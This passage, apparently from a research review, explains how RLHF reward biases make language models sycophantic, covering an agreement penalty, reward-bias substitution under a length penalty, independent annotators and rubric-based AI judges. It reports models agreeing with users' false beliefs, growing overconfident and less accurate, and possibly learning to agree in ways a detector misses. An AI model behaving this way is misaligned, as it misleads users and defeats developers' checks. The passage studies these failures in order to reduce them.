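Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a response agrees with a false belief:

$$r_{\text{corrected}}=r-\lambda A,\qquad \lambda=\max\!\left(0,\;\beta\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right).$$

In the muscle example, λ is 0.2 × 2, or 0.4, which cancels the reward gap and keeps agreement at 30%. The researchers prove that this penalty gives the policy closest to the ordinary RLHF result among all policies that agree no more often than the starting one. The penalty doesn't change the reward differences among agreeing responses or among correcting ones, so training can still improve their other qualities.

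The penalty stops sycophancy from growing but doesn't remove what the model learned during SFT. If the SFT model agrees with 30% of false beliefs, the corrected policy does too. To lower that rate, a developer must use a larger penalty or change the demonstrations.

Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take too much computation, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty that keeps average agreement steady. Agreement on individual prompts can still change a lot. Suppose two prompts both start at 30% agreement, and the reward gap is 0.8 on the first and zero on the second. At a β of 0.2, a shared penalty of 0.57 keeps their average at 30%, but agreement rises to 58% on the first prompt and falls to 2% on the second.

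The method also needs to detect false beliefs and agreement with them. This is hard when the user only implies a belief, or when the response endorses it by leaving out objections. A developer with a perfect detector would already have solved much of the problem. If the detector is imperfect, a policy trained against it may learn to agree in ways the detector misses.

Shapira and colleagues derived the penalty but did not train a model with it. Papadatos and Freedman had shown in 2024 that subtracting a measure of agreement reduces sycophancy in best-of-N sampling. Fein and colleagues had less success when they tried to remove agreement from reward models by deleting one direction in the models' internal activity. The method worked well for length and hedging, but for agreement it couldn't reduce support for wrong suggestions without also reducing support for right ones or causing other losses.

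### When a repair moves the bias

Correcting one bias changes which responses score highest, and those responses may have another fault. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues showed this with a length penalty in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026). They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO against a Skywork reward model, using four random seeds for each setting.

| Measure | No length penalty | Strongest length penalty |
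|---|---|---|
| Average response length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open factual questions (TriviaQA) | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The penalty shortened the responses as intended but made the model more confident and much less accurate. One likely reason for the extra confidence is that hedges take up tokens, so the penalty further discouraged them when the reward model already gave hedged responses lower scores. Sycophancy didn't change to a statistically significant degree. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test, however, didn't change, so a developer who tested only that and length would have concluded that the repair had worked.

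Lamparth and colleagues prove that an evaluator who scores a fixed set of responses can't reliably tell whether a repair removed a bias or moved it elsewhere, even if they know the true reward. In their proof, the same corrected reward succeeds with one reference policy and fails with another. To check a repair, a developer therefore has to optimise a policy against the corrected reward and measure several traits in its responses. None of the 30 published repairs they surveyed came with enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias without shifting it to another trait.

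The same test would suit an agreement penalty, which could make the policy vaguer, colder or too quick to contradict users who are right.

### Labels from people who didn't write the prompt

Shapira and colleagues suggest that bias towards agreement should be strongest when the person who wrote a prompt also labels the responses. Someone who believes that muscle turns into fat is likely to prefer an answer that says so. The researchers conjecture that independent annotators would produce less sycophantic rewards, but they don't test this.

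The benefit of independent annotators should depend on how common the misconception is. Suppose people who hold it choose the agreeing response 80% of the time, and everyone else chooses it 30% of the time. If the prompt's author holds the misconception and labels the responses, the agreeing response wins 80% of comparisons. If independent annotators label them and 20% share the misconception, it wins 40%, and the reward favours correction. If 60% share it, the agreeing response wins 60%, and the reward still favours the false belief.

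Independent annotators also have to recognise the mistake. Sharma and colleagues asked crowdworkers to compare persuasive responses that supported a misconception with responses that corrected it and explained why. The workers were not the users who held the beliefs, and they had no internet access. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. Letting annotators look things up might therefore help as much as separating them from the authors.

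Ratings from ordinary users, such as ChatGPT's thumbs-up, always come from the person who wrote the prompt. Those users know best whether an answer met their need, so replacing them with other raters would lose useful information about taste and relevance. A developer could keep users' ratings for these qualities and have independent, better-equipped annotators judge factual claims.

### AI feedback

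A language model can judge responses using written criteria, called a rubric. Shapira and colleagues see their results as support for this kind of feedback, since it could avoid annotators' biases. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested whether the rubric itself could introduce the same bias.

The researchers began with 3,602 values taken from real conversations between people and AI, and selected 20 that seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophancy, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. Claude Opus wrote the rubrics from instructions that didn't mention sycophancy. Under its rubric for social harmony, the judge still had to reward responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". For each value, another rubric favoured the opposite.

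The researchers then trained Llama 3.2 3B with GRPO under each rubric for 1,000 steps. Models trained to show the chosen values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases, compared with 36.9% for models trained under the opposite rubrics and 37.9% for those trained with a neutral judge. For all 20 values, models trained to show the value agreed inappropriately more often than those trained under the opposite rubric. The gap grew from 0.34 percentage points at step 10 to 1.66 at step 500 and 2.95 at the end, so longer training might have widened it further.

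This is good evidence that a well-meant rubric can teach sycophancy, but the effect was modest even though the researchers had chosen the values to produce it. With 20 values chosen at random, some rubrics increased sycophancy and others reduced it. For comparison, in the same study, placing a short profile of the user before the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 points across 14 models, without any training.

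AI feedback replaces the annotators' biases with those of the rubric and the AI judge. The judge may have learned from human labels and may have inherited other preferences from its base model. But a rubric is easier to inspect than the reasons behind thousands of human choices. A developer who finds a line about avoiding corrections in the rubric can delete it and train again.
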